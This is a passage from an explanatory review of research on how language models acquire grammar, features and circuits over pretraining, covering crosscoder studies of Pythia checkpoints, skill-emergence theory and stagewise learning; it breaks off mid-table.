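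Jian and Manning checked that the training text does not produce this pattern by itself. They built an exemplar-first baseline that only counts which words occur near each verb. As it processed more text, verbs of giving first became less alike and then more alike, and the groups separated clearly only after that. This is a fairly weak test, however, because counts from a few sentences are noisy, so any two verbs will look different at first. A more sophisticated exemplar model might smooth out the noise.

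The frequency account explains the result well. All 35 verbs of giving provide evidence that a recipient follows, but only sentences with "bequeath" show how that particular verb is used. The shared pattern is therefore much more common than any one verb's specific usage. For the same reason, the linear network in the animal example learns to tell birds from fish before it learns to tell one bird from another. A model may treat "give" and "sell" alike at first partly because it has not yet learned to tell them apart, since it learns coarse distinctions before fine ones.

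The network that learned modular addition developed in the opposite order, memorising answers before it learned a general method, but it was trained on the same data repeatedly. A language model is trained on mostly new text, so memorised examples rarely help it, while broad categories are useful immediately.

In a second experiment, Jian and Manning studied two grammatical patterns, transitivity and relative clauses. Transitivity is the difference between verbs such as "astounded", which need an object, and verbs such as "fallen", which don't. For relative clauses, an example is "the person that Optimus spoke with", where the noun that belongs after "with" has already appeared, so the model should not predict another one. In "the person thinks that Optimus spoke with", a noun still has to follow. For both patterns, behaviour that held across a class of verbs appeared as soon as any change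 was visible.

The model, however, began to respond to relative clauses at a median of step 950 with verbs like "speak" and step 1,900 with verbs like "give", so it did not learn the relative clause as one fully general rule.

The order in which the patterns appeared also looks more like the staged account. In all three runs, transitivity appeared before step 100, verb classes after step 100, and relative clauses, which link words further apart, around step 1,000 or later. Whether the model moved from concrete to abstract depends on what "abstract" means, because it learned general categories before particular verbs but local grammar before long-distance grammar. Jian and Manning acknowledge that the frequency of each construction could explain the order, and that they studied one architecture, one language and only patterns involving verbs.

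### Single skills and combinations from one fall in loss

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) propose a theory in which skills and their combinations improve together. They assume that understanding a short text takes $k$ skills, drawn at random from a large set. Their example is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence". To follow it, a reader has to resolve the pronoun "they", understand "because" and know something about demonstrations.

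A multiple-choice question can test whether a model has understood a text. Arora and Goyal assume that a model's mistakes on such questions closely track its excess loss. A model that has to guess who "they" are has 1 bit of excess loss, as with Janelle's pronoun.

Because each text draws on a random set of skills, mistakes on a small share of texts cannot ruin most of the skills. Let $\theta$ be the share of texts on which the model makes a mistake. Then at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the skills have an error rate of at most $\beta\theta$, provided that

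$$k\theta\left[p\log_2\frac{p}{\alpha} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-\alpha}\right] > H(\theta), \qquad p = \alpha\beta,$$

where $H(\theta) = -\theta\log_2\theta - (1-\theta)\log_2(1-\theta)$. If each text needs eight skills and the model makes mistakes on 10% of texts, at least 80% of the skills have an error rate of 31% or less. If mistakes fall to 5% of texts, that bound improves to 16%.

Arora and Goyal extend this to combinations of skills by joining the texts into random pairs. If 5% of texts contain a mistake, at most 10% of the pairs do. Each pair of texts draws on 16 skills, which they can treat as eight random pairs of skills. The same calculation then applies to skill pairs instead of single skills, so at least 80% of skill pairs have an error rate of 31% or less. Halving the excess loss thus brings pairs of skills to the level that single skills had before the halving.

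By one estimate, increasing both parameters and data tenfold roughly halves the excess loss, so three such increases would make a model as competent at combinations of eight skills as it originally was at single skills. A set of 10,000 skills has more than $10^{27}$ combinations of eight, so the larger model would have to handle many that never occurred in its training text.

In this theory, combinations of skills don't need a separate stage of learning, but they still reach any fixed threshold later than single skills do. The order that Liu and colleagues found in most cases is therefore as consistent with parts and combinations improving together as with the parts having to come first. Jian and Manning looked for the first sign of any change, and relative clauses showed none until long after the verb classes had separated, which is harder to reconcile with the two improving together. Frequency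 could explain the delay, since Arora and Goyal's theory also implies that common skills reach a given level sooner than rare ones.

The theory gives the loss claim some support, because it limits how badly a model with low excess loss can do on most skills. But "most" means most by frequency of use, so a model could fail at every rare skill without violating the bound. If abstract skills are rare, as Branwen thinks, the theory guarantees the least about them. The theory also takes scaling laws as given and does not model training, so it cannot predict the order in which a model learns things during a single run. It also treats skills as independent of each other. In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, a 2024 paper with a different skill graph, models acquire advanced skills from concepts and more basic skills rather than directly from text, which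 is closer to the staged account.

Arora and Goyal note that two models with the same loss can differ somewhat on language tasks. The difference can be considerable on the tasks Liu and colleagues designed. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained four 254-million-parameter models on about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Three had first trained on about 2.5 billion tokens of artificial data. They then tested all four models on 17 of Liu and colleagues' tasks.

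| Artificial data | Final perplexity | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.183 | 77.3% |
| Sorting and set operations | 11.088 | 76.8% |
| Nested brackets | 11.074 | 80.3% |
| Logical derivations | 11.074 | 87.4% |

The last two models ended with the same perplexity, but their scores differed by 7.1 points. The model that had started with logic did especially well on word forms, reading comprehension and composite tasks, where it beat the next best model by 5.5 to 6.7 points. Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one of the three pretrained models reached 80%. This favours the model that learned the most tasks and may exaggerate the gap. On a standard grammar test, all four models reached about 80% within the first 10 to 25 billion tokens and then stayed close together, so neither grammar scores nor loss would have revealed the difference.

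## What features and circuits inside the model show over training

Neither loss nor grammar scores explain why one of Cheng and colleagues' models was better at composite tasks, so the reason must lie inside the models. Researchers can look for such differences by tracking features across checkpoints. They can identify when a feature appears without choosing a prompt or a pass mark, which avoids some of the problems with dating a skill. The findings loosely fit the order claim, though these methods also have faults.

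### Following one feature through training

Because a language model stores its features in overlapping directions, a single entry of its vectors rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that tries to pull the features apart. It rewrites the model's vector $a$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

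The code $f$ has one number for each feature in the dictionary, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the features' directions. For instance, the vector for "keys" might be reconstructed as 2.1 times a direction for plural nouns plus 0.8 times a direction for household objects. Training lowers the sum of the squared difference between $a$ and its reconstruction $\hat a$ and a penalty for active features. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features for every token, and none of them would need to correspond to a recognizable concept.

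One could train a separate dictionary for each checkpoint, but feature 500 in one dictionary has nothing to do with feature 500 in the next, and matching them up afterwards is error-prone. A crosscoder solves this by fitting one dictionary to all the checkpoints at once:

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\theta} W^{\theta}_{\text{enc}}\,a^{\theta}(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^{\theta}(x) = W^{\theta}_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b^{\theta}_{\text{dec}}$$

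Here $x$ is a token in its context, and $\theta$ runs over the checkpoints. All checkpoints share the code $f(x)$, but each has its own decoder. A plural-noun feature therefore keeps the same index throughout training, while its decoder vector can change in direction and norm. The norm serves as a measure of the feature's strength at each checkpoint. The penalty grows with the feature's activity multiplied by this norm. If a checkpoint has no trace of the feature, a long decoder vector there increases both the penalty and the reconstruction error, so minimizing them shrinks the vector towards zero.

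The crosscoder determines whether a feature is active on a token using every checkpoint, including the finished model, so the strength it gives for a feature at step 500 could depend on what the model learned later. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, checked this by training probes on one checkpoint at a time to detect when a feature was active. The probes' errors and the decoder norms had an average correlation of −0.87. A feature with a large decoder norm at a checkpoint can usually be detected from that checkpoint alone.

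### The turn near step 1,000

Ge and colleagues fitted crosscoders to middle-layer vectors from 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Their largest dictionary, for the smaller model, had 98,304 features, 128 times the number of dimensions in the model's vectors.

Most features fall into two groups. Some are present in the untrained network, weaken abruptly around step 128, recover, and then slowly fade. The others start to form around step 1,000 and peak at various later points. Most of these last for more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints, which is nearly all of the 21 from step 1,000 or later. Most features also change direction sharply at about step 1,000, turning almost 90 degrees, and then turn only gradually.

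An untrained network already has features. Its random weights scramble each token's vector but do not erase it, so "dog" and "cat" remain distinguishable in a middle layer. These initial features mostly carry information about single tokens, which makes them the most concrete kind. Single-token features therefore come first partly because the model has them before training begins.

Learning unigram and bigram statistics may explain why the loss falls so fast before step 1,000, even if few new features form in that period. Ge and colleagues found that the model's unigram and bigram probabilities soon came close to those of real text, while the training loss approached the lowest value that these statistics allow. They call this the statistical learning phase, and the period after it the feature learning phase. The timing agrees well with Belrose and colleagues' tests of Pythia models on artificial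 text.

The features also take up space differently in the two phases. Ge and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

$W_i$ is the feature's decoder vector at one checkpoint, and $\hat W_i$ is the same vector scaled to length 1. A feature at right angles to all others has $D_i = 1$, and two equally strong features in the same direction each have $D_i = 1/2$. The sum of $D_i$ over all features fell before the turn and rose after it, eventually reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M. Ge and colleagues suggest that the model squeezes the initial features together to make room for new ones.

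The two-phase pattern also appeared in two more Pythia-160M runs with different random seeds, in a GPT-2 model, and when the researchers fitted the crosscoder to a different text dataset. The transition between the phases is therefore one of the better-established facts about how representations develop, at least in small and medium-sized models.

The date of the turn is approximate, because the neighbouring checkpoints are at steps 512 and 2,000. The model may also represent something abstract before the turn. A feature that exists at only two or three of the 32 checkpoints contributes little to the total reconstruction, so a crosscoder may not learn a dictionary entry for it. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues found that the loss is already sensitive to parts of speech before step 1,000.

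### Whether later features are more complex

To test the order claim, Ge and colleagues randomly sampled 100 features that form during training. They had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 rate each feature's complexity from 1 to 5, based on the ten passages where the feature was most active. A feature for a single word scores 1, one for synonyms or words of the same class scores 2, and one for varied contexts that share an interesting theme scores 5.

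A feature's complexity correlated with the time of its peak at $r = 0.309$ ($p = 0.002$). Complexity therefore accounts for about a tenth of the variance in peak time ($r^2 = 0.095$). With only 100 features, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.48. More complex features probably do tend to peak later, but with many exceptions.

Other design choices make the result hard to compare with the order claim. The correlation is with when a feature is strongest, and a feature could appear at step 1,000 but peak at step 100,000. The sample also left out the initial features, which are simple and early, so including them would probably have strengthened the correlation. Rare features may well get higher complexity ratings than common ones, in which case the frequency account predicts the same correlation. Ge and colleagues do not separate complexity from how often a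 feature is active.

They also looked for three well-known types of feature in Pythia-6.9B. Features that respond to the preceding token arose mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which recognise that a pair of tokens has occurred before, arose later, mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Context-sensitive features, which are active at many positions within a narrow kind of text, arose mostly in the same period as induction features.

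The mechanism of induction gives a reason to expect this order. An induction head predicts that a token will be followed by whatever followed it last time. It depends on an earlier head that marks each token with the one before it, so the earlier head has to form first, however useful induction would be. Induction is a better example of one skill depending on another than most of the composite tasks that Liu, Sun and colleagues tested, because researchers know how it works.

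The late dates for context-sensitive features are less certain. In Pythia-160M, Ge and colleagues found three features that respond to long passages of repeated text, each during a separate stretch of training. After step 2,000, almost every checkpoint had exactly one such feature, but larger dictionaries divided the period among more features. The last of them seems to be learned late, even though the model has had a very similar feature for most of training. Ge and colleagues say that such splitting is rare and mainly affects features that are active often. Context-sensitive features are by definition active often within their contexts, so they may be among those affected.

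### Features that the model uses

A feature can be present without affecting the output, so Ge and colleagues also tested which features Pythia-160M uses. They estimated each feature's effect on an answer by multiplying its activity by the gradient of the answer's score with respect to that activity. Then they removed either the features with the largest estimated effects or all the others.

One task was to choose "are" over "is" after "The teachers near the desk". Across the checkpoints, removing a few tens of features disrupted the model's performance, and keeping only a few tens restored it. Randomly chosen features had much less effect. In a harder task, the model had to identify who received an object. Removing the top features greatly reduced performance, but keeping only those features did not restore it, so the model must also have used other parts of its computation.

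Among the features for subject-verb agreement, those for plural nouns appeared before those that mark a phrase such as "near the desk" or its end. This order makes sense because the model can use a plural feature alone in "The teachers are", while a feature for the end of the phrase helps with agreement only if the model also knows that the subject is plural. Different features for the intervening phrase then had the largest effect at different points in training, so the model kept changing how it did the task.

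### From pieces of words to grammatical groups

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied agreement more closely in three models with about a billion parameters each. They fitted crosscoders to three checkpoints at a time and measured how much each feature mattered at each one. A feature's effect is the change in

$$m = \log p(\text{wrong verb}) - \log p(\text{correct verb})$$

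when its activity is set to zero, which they estimated from gradients. They then divided the size of the effect at each checkpoint by the total for the three. A share of 1 means that the feature matters at that checkpoint only.

For Pythia-1B, the researchers chose checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens. The first two are at about steps 500 and 2,000, before and after the turning point that Ge and colleagues found. They labelled the most important features by hand.

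| The feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| the word piece "man", as in "manned" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| compound nouns, mainly in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

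The early model relies mainly on features for particular pieces of words, while the later models rely mainly on features for grammatical groups. This is a move towards abstraction in the sense that the later features are more general across surface forms. The move is uneven, since the "man" feature nearly disappears and then returns, and prepositions, a small and closed class of words, get their own feature only late in training.

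Accuracy on the agreement tests rose from near 50% at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion, then levelled off. Many of the features that mattered at the final checkpoint (286 billion tokens) were already important at 4 billion, but a clear cluster was important only at the final checkpoint. OLMo-1B's accuracy also mostly levelled off, after 33 billion tokens, but more abstract features continued to appear until 3 trillion, such as one for plural nouns that describe people's jobs or skills.

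This shows that a test score can miss changes in how a model represents grammar. It is compatible with the claim that lower loss means more abstract representations, since a model's loss normally keeps falling over the same period. If anything, loss is the better measure here, because it can keep falling after the test score reaches its maximum.

The third model, BLOOM-1B, was trained on many languages, so its features can also be general in the sense of serving several languages. At 6 billion tokens, it had separate features for some grammatical functions in different languages. Later, features that served several languages became more common, such as one for relative pronouns and one for words meaning "boss". Bayazit and colleagues counted how many of the ten most important features each pair of languages shared. For English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the number fell slightly between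 6 and 55 billion tokens and was much higher at 341 billion, although accuracy was about the same at 55 and 341 billion. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the others, and most of the features Hindi shared were for punctuation.

The move from word pieces to groups seems to conflict with Jian and Manning's finding that GPT-2 learned classes of verbs before it learned how individual verbs behave. The results may differ because one concerns features inside the model and the other concerns its predictions. Features can begin with single tokens and become more general, since a token's identity is available in the vectors from the start. Predictions initially reflect no information about any verb, so they can start coarse and become more specific.

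The evidence is also weaker for early checkpoints. Bayazit and colleagues note that features from these checkpoints are generally harder to interpret, that labelling is partly subjective, and that gradient estimates do not guarantee a causal effect. A labeller who finds no common theme in a feature's examples may instead label it with the word piece those examples share, which could make early features look more concrete than they are.

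### When the output lags behind the hidden state

A model turns its final vector, or hidden state, into scores for the possible next tokens with a matrix that has one row per token, which He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, call the readout. The score of token $v$ is

$$\ell_v = h\cdot w_v,$$

where $h$ is the hidden state and $w_v$ is the token's row. The readout starts out random and has to be learned too. A token's score can therefore improve because the hidden state has changed, because the row has changed, or both.

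He and colleagues separated these with probes, which bypass the readout, and with swaps, which compute the scores by applying one checkpoint's readout to another checkpoint's hidden state.

By step 512 of training Pythia-6.9B, a probe could tell almost perfectly whether the subject of a phrase such as "The keys to the cabinet" was singular or plural, but the model still chose between "are" and "is" at chance. That choice depends only on the difference between the two words' rows in the unembedding matrix, which did not yet line up with the direction in which the hidden state encoded number. Applying unembedding matrices from later intermediate checkpoints to the step-512 hidden states did no better, so the hidden states must also have had to change before the model could use the information.

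For predicting text in general, much of the delay was in the readout. He and colleagues combined hidden states from step 256 of Pythia-1B with the readout from step 1,000, and the loss on Wikipedia text fell by 1.50 nats. With hidden states from step 512, it fell by 0.15 nats. The earlier comparisons found different representations at equal loss, but here the same hidden states gave losses 1.5 nats apart. This is a serious problem for the loss claim early in training, because loss can drop a lot without the representations becoming any more abstract.

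In all three Pythia sizes that He and colleagues studied, the output matrix changed most between steps 512 and about 1,600, around the time of the turn in the middle layers. Its rows also became organised by meaning. The researchers trained probes to recognise 35 broad word categories, such as nouns for animals, from the rows of Pythia-160M's output matrix. Median accuracy rose from 50% at the start of training to 87% at the end, and all 35 categories were recognisable by step 1,000. Word meanings thus begin to shape the output matrix while the model's predictions are still close to bigram statistics.

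To test whether the readout's learning speed matters, He and colleagues trained small models that differed only in the readout's learning rate. Quadrupling the normal rate lowered the loss after 0.27 billion tokens by 1.20 nats, but the final losses of all the runs were within 0.06 nats of each other. They trained each model only once. The readout made up about 42% of the parameters, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so the effect may be smaller in larger models.

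A slow readout is mostly a problem at the start of training. Later, each checkpoint's hidden states worked best with the readout from that checkpoint or a neighbouring one. The task orders that Liu, Sun and colleagues reported start after this early period, so a slow readout is unlikely to explain them. Dates within the first few thousand steps, including Jian and Manning's, may partly reflect when a model learned to express a distinction rather than when it first represented it.

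### Geometry that reverses while the loss falls

Individual features might miss changes in the overall shape of the representations. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many directions a model's final vectors effectively use. If $p_i$ is the share of the vectors' variance along the $i$-th main direction, the effective rank is

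$$R = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

With two directions that have half the variance each, $R$ is 2. If one has 90% and the other 10%, $R$ is about 1.4.

In Pythia and OLMo models, the loss fell almost without interruption, but the effective rank fell, rose and fell again. It first dropped quickly at the start of training, while the learning rate was still rising and the models' output was repetitive and ignored the context. It then grew two- to threefold, as the models' probabilities came closer to those of an n-gram model that uses the longest matching run of tokens in the training data. Towards the end of this growth, the probabilities stopped getting closer, and the variance began to concentrate in fewer directions again. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA came in this last period.

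Li and colleagues associate the expansion with memorising short patterns and the later contraction with using long contexts. The first link agrees with Michaelov and colleagues' finding that predictions come to resemble 5-grams early in training. The second link is weaker, because better quiz scores may again come from storing more facts. Li and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational.

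These reversals rule out the simple idea that representations become steadily more compressed as loss falls. They do not refute the loss claim, because if loss only ever falls during a run, each loss value corresponds to one moment and so to one geometry. A contraction also does not mean that a model can do without its minor directions. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten main directions of Pythia-1B's vectors, its accuracy on a science test fell from 84% to 23%, about the level of guessing. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 85%.

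A toy linear model with no hierarchy also reproduced the three periods. It needed only classes of unequal frequency, fewer dimensions than classes, and the cross-entropy loss. Common classes separated first, and rare ones later had to share the directions already in use. With equal frequencies or enough dimensions, the late contraction disappeared. The frequency account can thus explain the change in geometry without any rise in abstraction.

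### Memorising heads beside simple algorithms

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, found very different kinds of computation within one small attention-only transformer, which had two layers of eight heads each. The staged account, by contrast, describes a model as if all of it were at one level.

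Researchers estimated the complexity of each attention head with a version of the local learning coefficient, which is also used to mark stages of training. Roughly, this involves changing the head's weights slightly and measuring how much the loss rises. If many changes leave the loss about the same, the coefficient is low, which means the head's solution takes little information to specify.

The heads' curves were similar at first and then diverged. By the end of training, two heads in the second layer were induction heads. Another matched brackets and quotation marks. Several others had memorised common sequences of three or four tokens, sometimes with gaps. The coefficient was lower for heads that followed simple algorithms than for heads that memorised, and it rose with the number of sequences memorised.

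The model kept its memorisation when it acquired an algorithm, so a single loss value reflected both. Some heads did change roles. Early in training, the memorising heads in both layers seemed to work independently. Later, those in the first layer stopped storing some simple sequences and began to support those in the second. When Wang and colleagues cut the connection to the bracket-matching head, the loss on nested brackets rose, but only from the point in training when they had expected the roles to change. Nested structure is more abstract in the linguist's sense, and the model built it partly from components that had previously stored short sequences.

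Wang and colleagues use "complexity" in nearly the opposite sense to the ratings that Ge and colleagues used. For Wang and colleagues, an induction head is simple because a short rule describes it, and a list of memorised phrases is complex. On the rating scale, a feature for one fixed word gets the lowest score. When a general rule replaces many special cases, complexity can therefore rise on the rating scale but fall by Wang and colleagues' measure.

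It is uncertain how far this carries over to large models. Wang and colleagues cannot guarantee the coefficient's exact values, although they have reason to trust the ranking of heads. In a full transformer, other layers could also store phrases, so the attention heads might memorise less.

### How far feature dictionaries can be trusted

The dictionary of features that a sparse autoencoder learns depends on its random seed as well as on the model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which two sparse autoencoders trained on the same Llama model and data, but with different seeds, shared only 30% of their features. If a feature that seems to emerge at step 20,000 would be missing from a second dictionary, we can learn little about the model from that feature's history.

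Delisle and Tan found that the features that seem most important are often the least reproducible. The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the model's vectors at a few positions. These can put nearly all the variance along one direction. An autoencoder can rebuild that direction from a handful of partly aligned features whose other components cancel out, and the set differs from seed to seed. Removing one of these features disrupts the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, so the feature looks important.

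Both models that Ge and colleagues studied are affected. A single direction accounted for 93% of the variance in the middle layers of Pythia-160M and 96% in those of Pythia-6.9B. In these and three other models, on average, between 43 and 48 of the 50 most important features did not appear in a second dictionary, compared with only 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

Massive activations also inflate the usual measure of a dictionary's quality, the share of variance it explains. If the dominant direction holds a share $w$ of the variance and the dictionary reproduces it almost perfectly, then

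$$\text{unexplained share of the rest} \approx \frac{\text{unexplained share of the total}}{1-w}.$$

With $w = 0.934$, as in Pythia-160M, the factor is about 15. A dictionary that explained 98% of the total variance could leave 30% of the variance outside $w$ unexplained, and most of the interesting features are in that remaining 6.6%.

Delisle and Tan's figures are for sparse autoencoders, and crosscoders may behave differently. Ge and colleagues scaled each checkpoint's vectors to the same average length, but multiplying all of them by one number does not change the share along any direction. Their agreement test may still have avoided much of the problem, because they ranked features by how their activity differed between sentences with singular and plural subjects. A feature that only helps to rebuild the dominant direction should be about equally active in both. Bayazit and colleagues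 ranked features by the effect of removing them, which gives less protection, though they measured that effect on the choice between two verbs rather than on the overall loss.

Training the dictionary without the dominant direction largely solves the problem for the most important features. In the affected models, at least 73% of the top 50 features then recurred with a different seed, though across whole dictionaries still only 44% to 68% did. Delisle and Tan also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that dictionaries from different seeds cover largely the same space even when their individual features differ. Results about thousands of features together, such as the turn near step 1,000, should therefore be more reliable than results about the development of any one feature.

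Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, fitted sparse autoencoders to Pythia models and to versions of them with random weights. In many settings, the standard quality measures and automatic explanations did not distinguish the two. This makes some sense, since an untrained network still carries the identity of each token, but it means that a dictionary of easily explained features is not evidence that the model has learned anything. Claude's complexity scores are a different measure, and they did vary with training time. However, they come from one rater who saw ten examples of each feature. Ratings by people, or of features from an untrained network, would make the scores easier to interpret.

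### A confused period between simple and clear abstractions

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher then at OpenAI, suspected that models might become harder to interpret for a time as they get stronger, because their abstractions are confused, and then become easier again. The staged account instead assumes that abstractions become steadily better organised as models improve. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), a post by Evan Hubinger, describes Olah's view, but Hubinger cautions that this is his own interpretation and may differ from what Olah believes.

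The idea came from networks that classify images. A later forum post, *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, discusses whether it also applies to language models but leaves the question open. Nobody seems to have tested it directly on them.

Some checkpoint evidence looks a little like such a dip. In Pythia, the readable single-token features weaken before the new features have formed, and in BLOOM the four European languages shared slightly fewer features midway through training than at the start. But Bayazit and colleagues found early features the hardest to interpret, which suggests that interpretability improves steadily. The conjecture is also about stronger and weaker models, for which checkpoints of one model are only a rough substitute.

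A proper test would compare how clear the features are across a series of increasingly strong models. The automatic scores that Heap and colleagues examined are poorly suited to this, because they are often as high for a random network as for a trained one. People would have to judge the features without knowing which model each came from, with features from an untrained network mixed in as a baseline.

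## Whether learning comes in stages or continuously

The Pythia models replace many of their features within a short period around step 1,000, which looks like a boundary between two stages. If learning comes in stages, there should be several such boundaries, with a different kind of learning after each one. The best evidence for that comes from small models. In large models the loss usually falls smoothly, and sudden changes may or may not be happening during that fall.

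### Stages in the shape of the loss surface

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for stages without deciding beforehand what the model should learn in each. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, they tracked the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the loss constrains a model's weights.

In a network with only three weights, let $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ be the weights' distances from their trained values. If the loss rises as $w_1^2 + w_2^2 + w_3^2$, each weight adds 1/2 to the coefficient, for a total of 3/2. If the loss does not depend on $w_3$, the network is not using that weight, and the coefficient is 1. If the loss depends on $w_3$ only through $w_3^4$, which is very flat near zero, the third weight adds 1/4. The coefficient does not depend on steepness, so replacing $w_1^2$ with $10w_1^2$ leaves it unchanged. Roughly, the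 coefficient is half the number of weights that the solution uses, and a higher value means a more complex solution.

For a whole language model, researchers can only estimate the coefficient, in the same way as they do for single attention heads.

A result about Bayesian learning gives some reason to expect stages. A Bayesian learner favours the region of weights with the lowest free energy, which for $n$ examples is approximately

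$$F \approx nL + \lambda \ln n,$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\lambda$ the coefficient. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 nats lower than a simple one but a coefficient 10 higher. Its better predictions are worth $0.01n$ and its complexity costs $10\ln n$. The two balance at about 9,100 examples, where the learner switches quite suddenly from the simple solution to the complex one. Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, and Hoogland and colleagues use the result only as an analogy.

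They trained a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters on text from the Pile. They placed a boundary between stages wherever the coefficient briefly stopped changing, which gave five.

| Steps | Change in loss | Change in coefficient | What the model acquires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | bigram predictions |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | common sequences of three or four tokens |
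| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | induction heads |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | nothing found |

The researchers then looked for changes that coincided with the stages. Around the end of the first stage, the model's predictions came closest to bigram statistics, within 0.3 nats of the lowest possible value. In the second stage, the model began to use the vectors that encode each token's position. Setting those vectors to zero had made little difference before, but now it raised the loss.

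The next two stages produced the induction circuit, which Olsson and colleagues had described in similar models in 2022. Two previous-token heads formed in the first layer, followed by two induction heads in the second layer. The model got better at using its context as the induction heads formed. But the heads had begun to exchange information during the second stage, before their attention patterns or the model's output visibly changed, so even the clearest stage in this model began during the one before it.

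Hoogland and colleagues cannot explain why the coefficient fell in the third stage, though they suspect interactions between heads. They also found no significant change in the model during the fifth stage, even though it makes up two-thirds of the run and the loss fell almost as much in it as during the formation of induction heads. They call the stages approximate. Training runs with different seeds divided into similar stages, but the researchers do not claim that models with other architectures or data would.

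The order of learning, from bigrams to longer sequences to induction, agrees with the evidence from Pythia. But none of the reported changes concerns grammar or meaning, so these stages are evidence for only the bottom of Branwen's list.

A second model in the same study became less general at a later stage. It had about 50,000 parameters and had to infer a hidden linear rule from pairs of numbers in its context. At first it always answered close to zero, the best guess for a model that ignores the context. Then it learned to use the examples. In the next two stages, its loss fell only slightly and the coefficient dropped by 12.3 and then by 44.1, as many of its weights shrank to zero. The model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones.

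### A masked model that learns syntax suddenly

In a few models, the loss itself drops suddenly. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a masked language model, with three random seeds, and each time its loss fell steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000.

They found two changes within that drop. First, some attention heads began to specialise in grammatical links. When the model fills in "nests" in "the bird builds ugly nests", for example, one head may attend to "ugly" and another to "builds". The researchers used the attention weights to guess which words were linked, and compared the guesses with linguists' annotations. The match between them improved abruptly, then levelled off while the loss was still falling. Second, the model's score rose sharply on BLiMP, a test in which it has to pick the grammatical sentence from each of many pairs.

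To find out whether the grammatical ability depended on the attention pattern, they added a term to the training objective:

$$L' = L + \lambda \sum_{i,j} \gamma_{ij}$$

The sum is over pairs of grammatically linked words $i$ and $j$, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is the largest attention weight between them. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses syntactic attention, and a negative $\lambda$ promotes it. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps.

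| Syntactic attention | Loss, without the extra term | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |

When the researchers suppressed syntactic attention throughout training, neither jump clearly appeared. This is better evidence of dependence than the order in which skills emerge, because they intervened during training. They conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for complex grammar. That may be slightly too strong, since a score of 67% is well above the 50% expected from guessing. They also acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of the grammar. The penalty also stops the model from attending to words that are useful for many predictions, so part of the lower score may reflect general damage to the model.

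The suppressed model improved suddenly at about step 6,000. Chen and colleagues attribute this to an alternative strategy that depends less on how close words are to the missing one. If they stopped the suppression before that point, the jump in syntactic attention came sooner and was larger, and the model ended up slightly better than the ordinary one, though the advantage faded with longer training. If they continued well past it, the jump never came. Models performed worst when the suppression ended during the sudden improvement. The two strategies therefore compete, and a model that goes far enough with one may never develop the other, which does not fit a fixed sequence of levels.

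The table also fits poorly with the claim that lower loss means more abstract representations. The model with promoted attention did as well on grammar as the ordinary model, although its loss was 0.62 higher. It also scored 7 points higher than the model with suppressed attention, which had a lower loss. These models were trained on different objectives, so the comparison does not contradict the finding that models trained in the same way have similar abilities at equal loss.

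### How sharp steps add up to a smooth curve

Large models that predict the next token rarely show such a clear drop in average loss. This does not rule out learning in stages, as a small example shows.

Imagine a model whose excess loss falls from 1 bit to zero at a constant rate over 10,000 steps. To get there it has to learn 500 grammatical skills and 500 reasoning skills, each worth 0.001 bits. Here are three ways it could be halfway through at step 5,000:

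| How the model learns | Excess loss | Grammatical skills | Reasoning skills |
|---|---|---|---|
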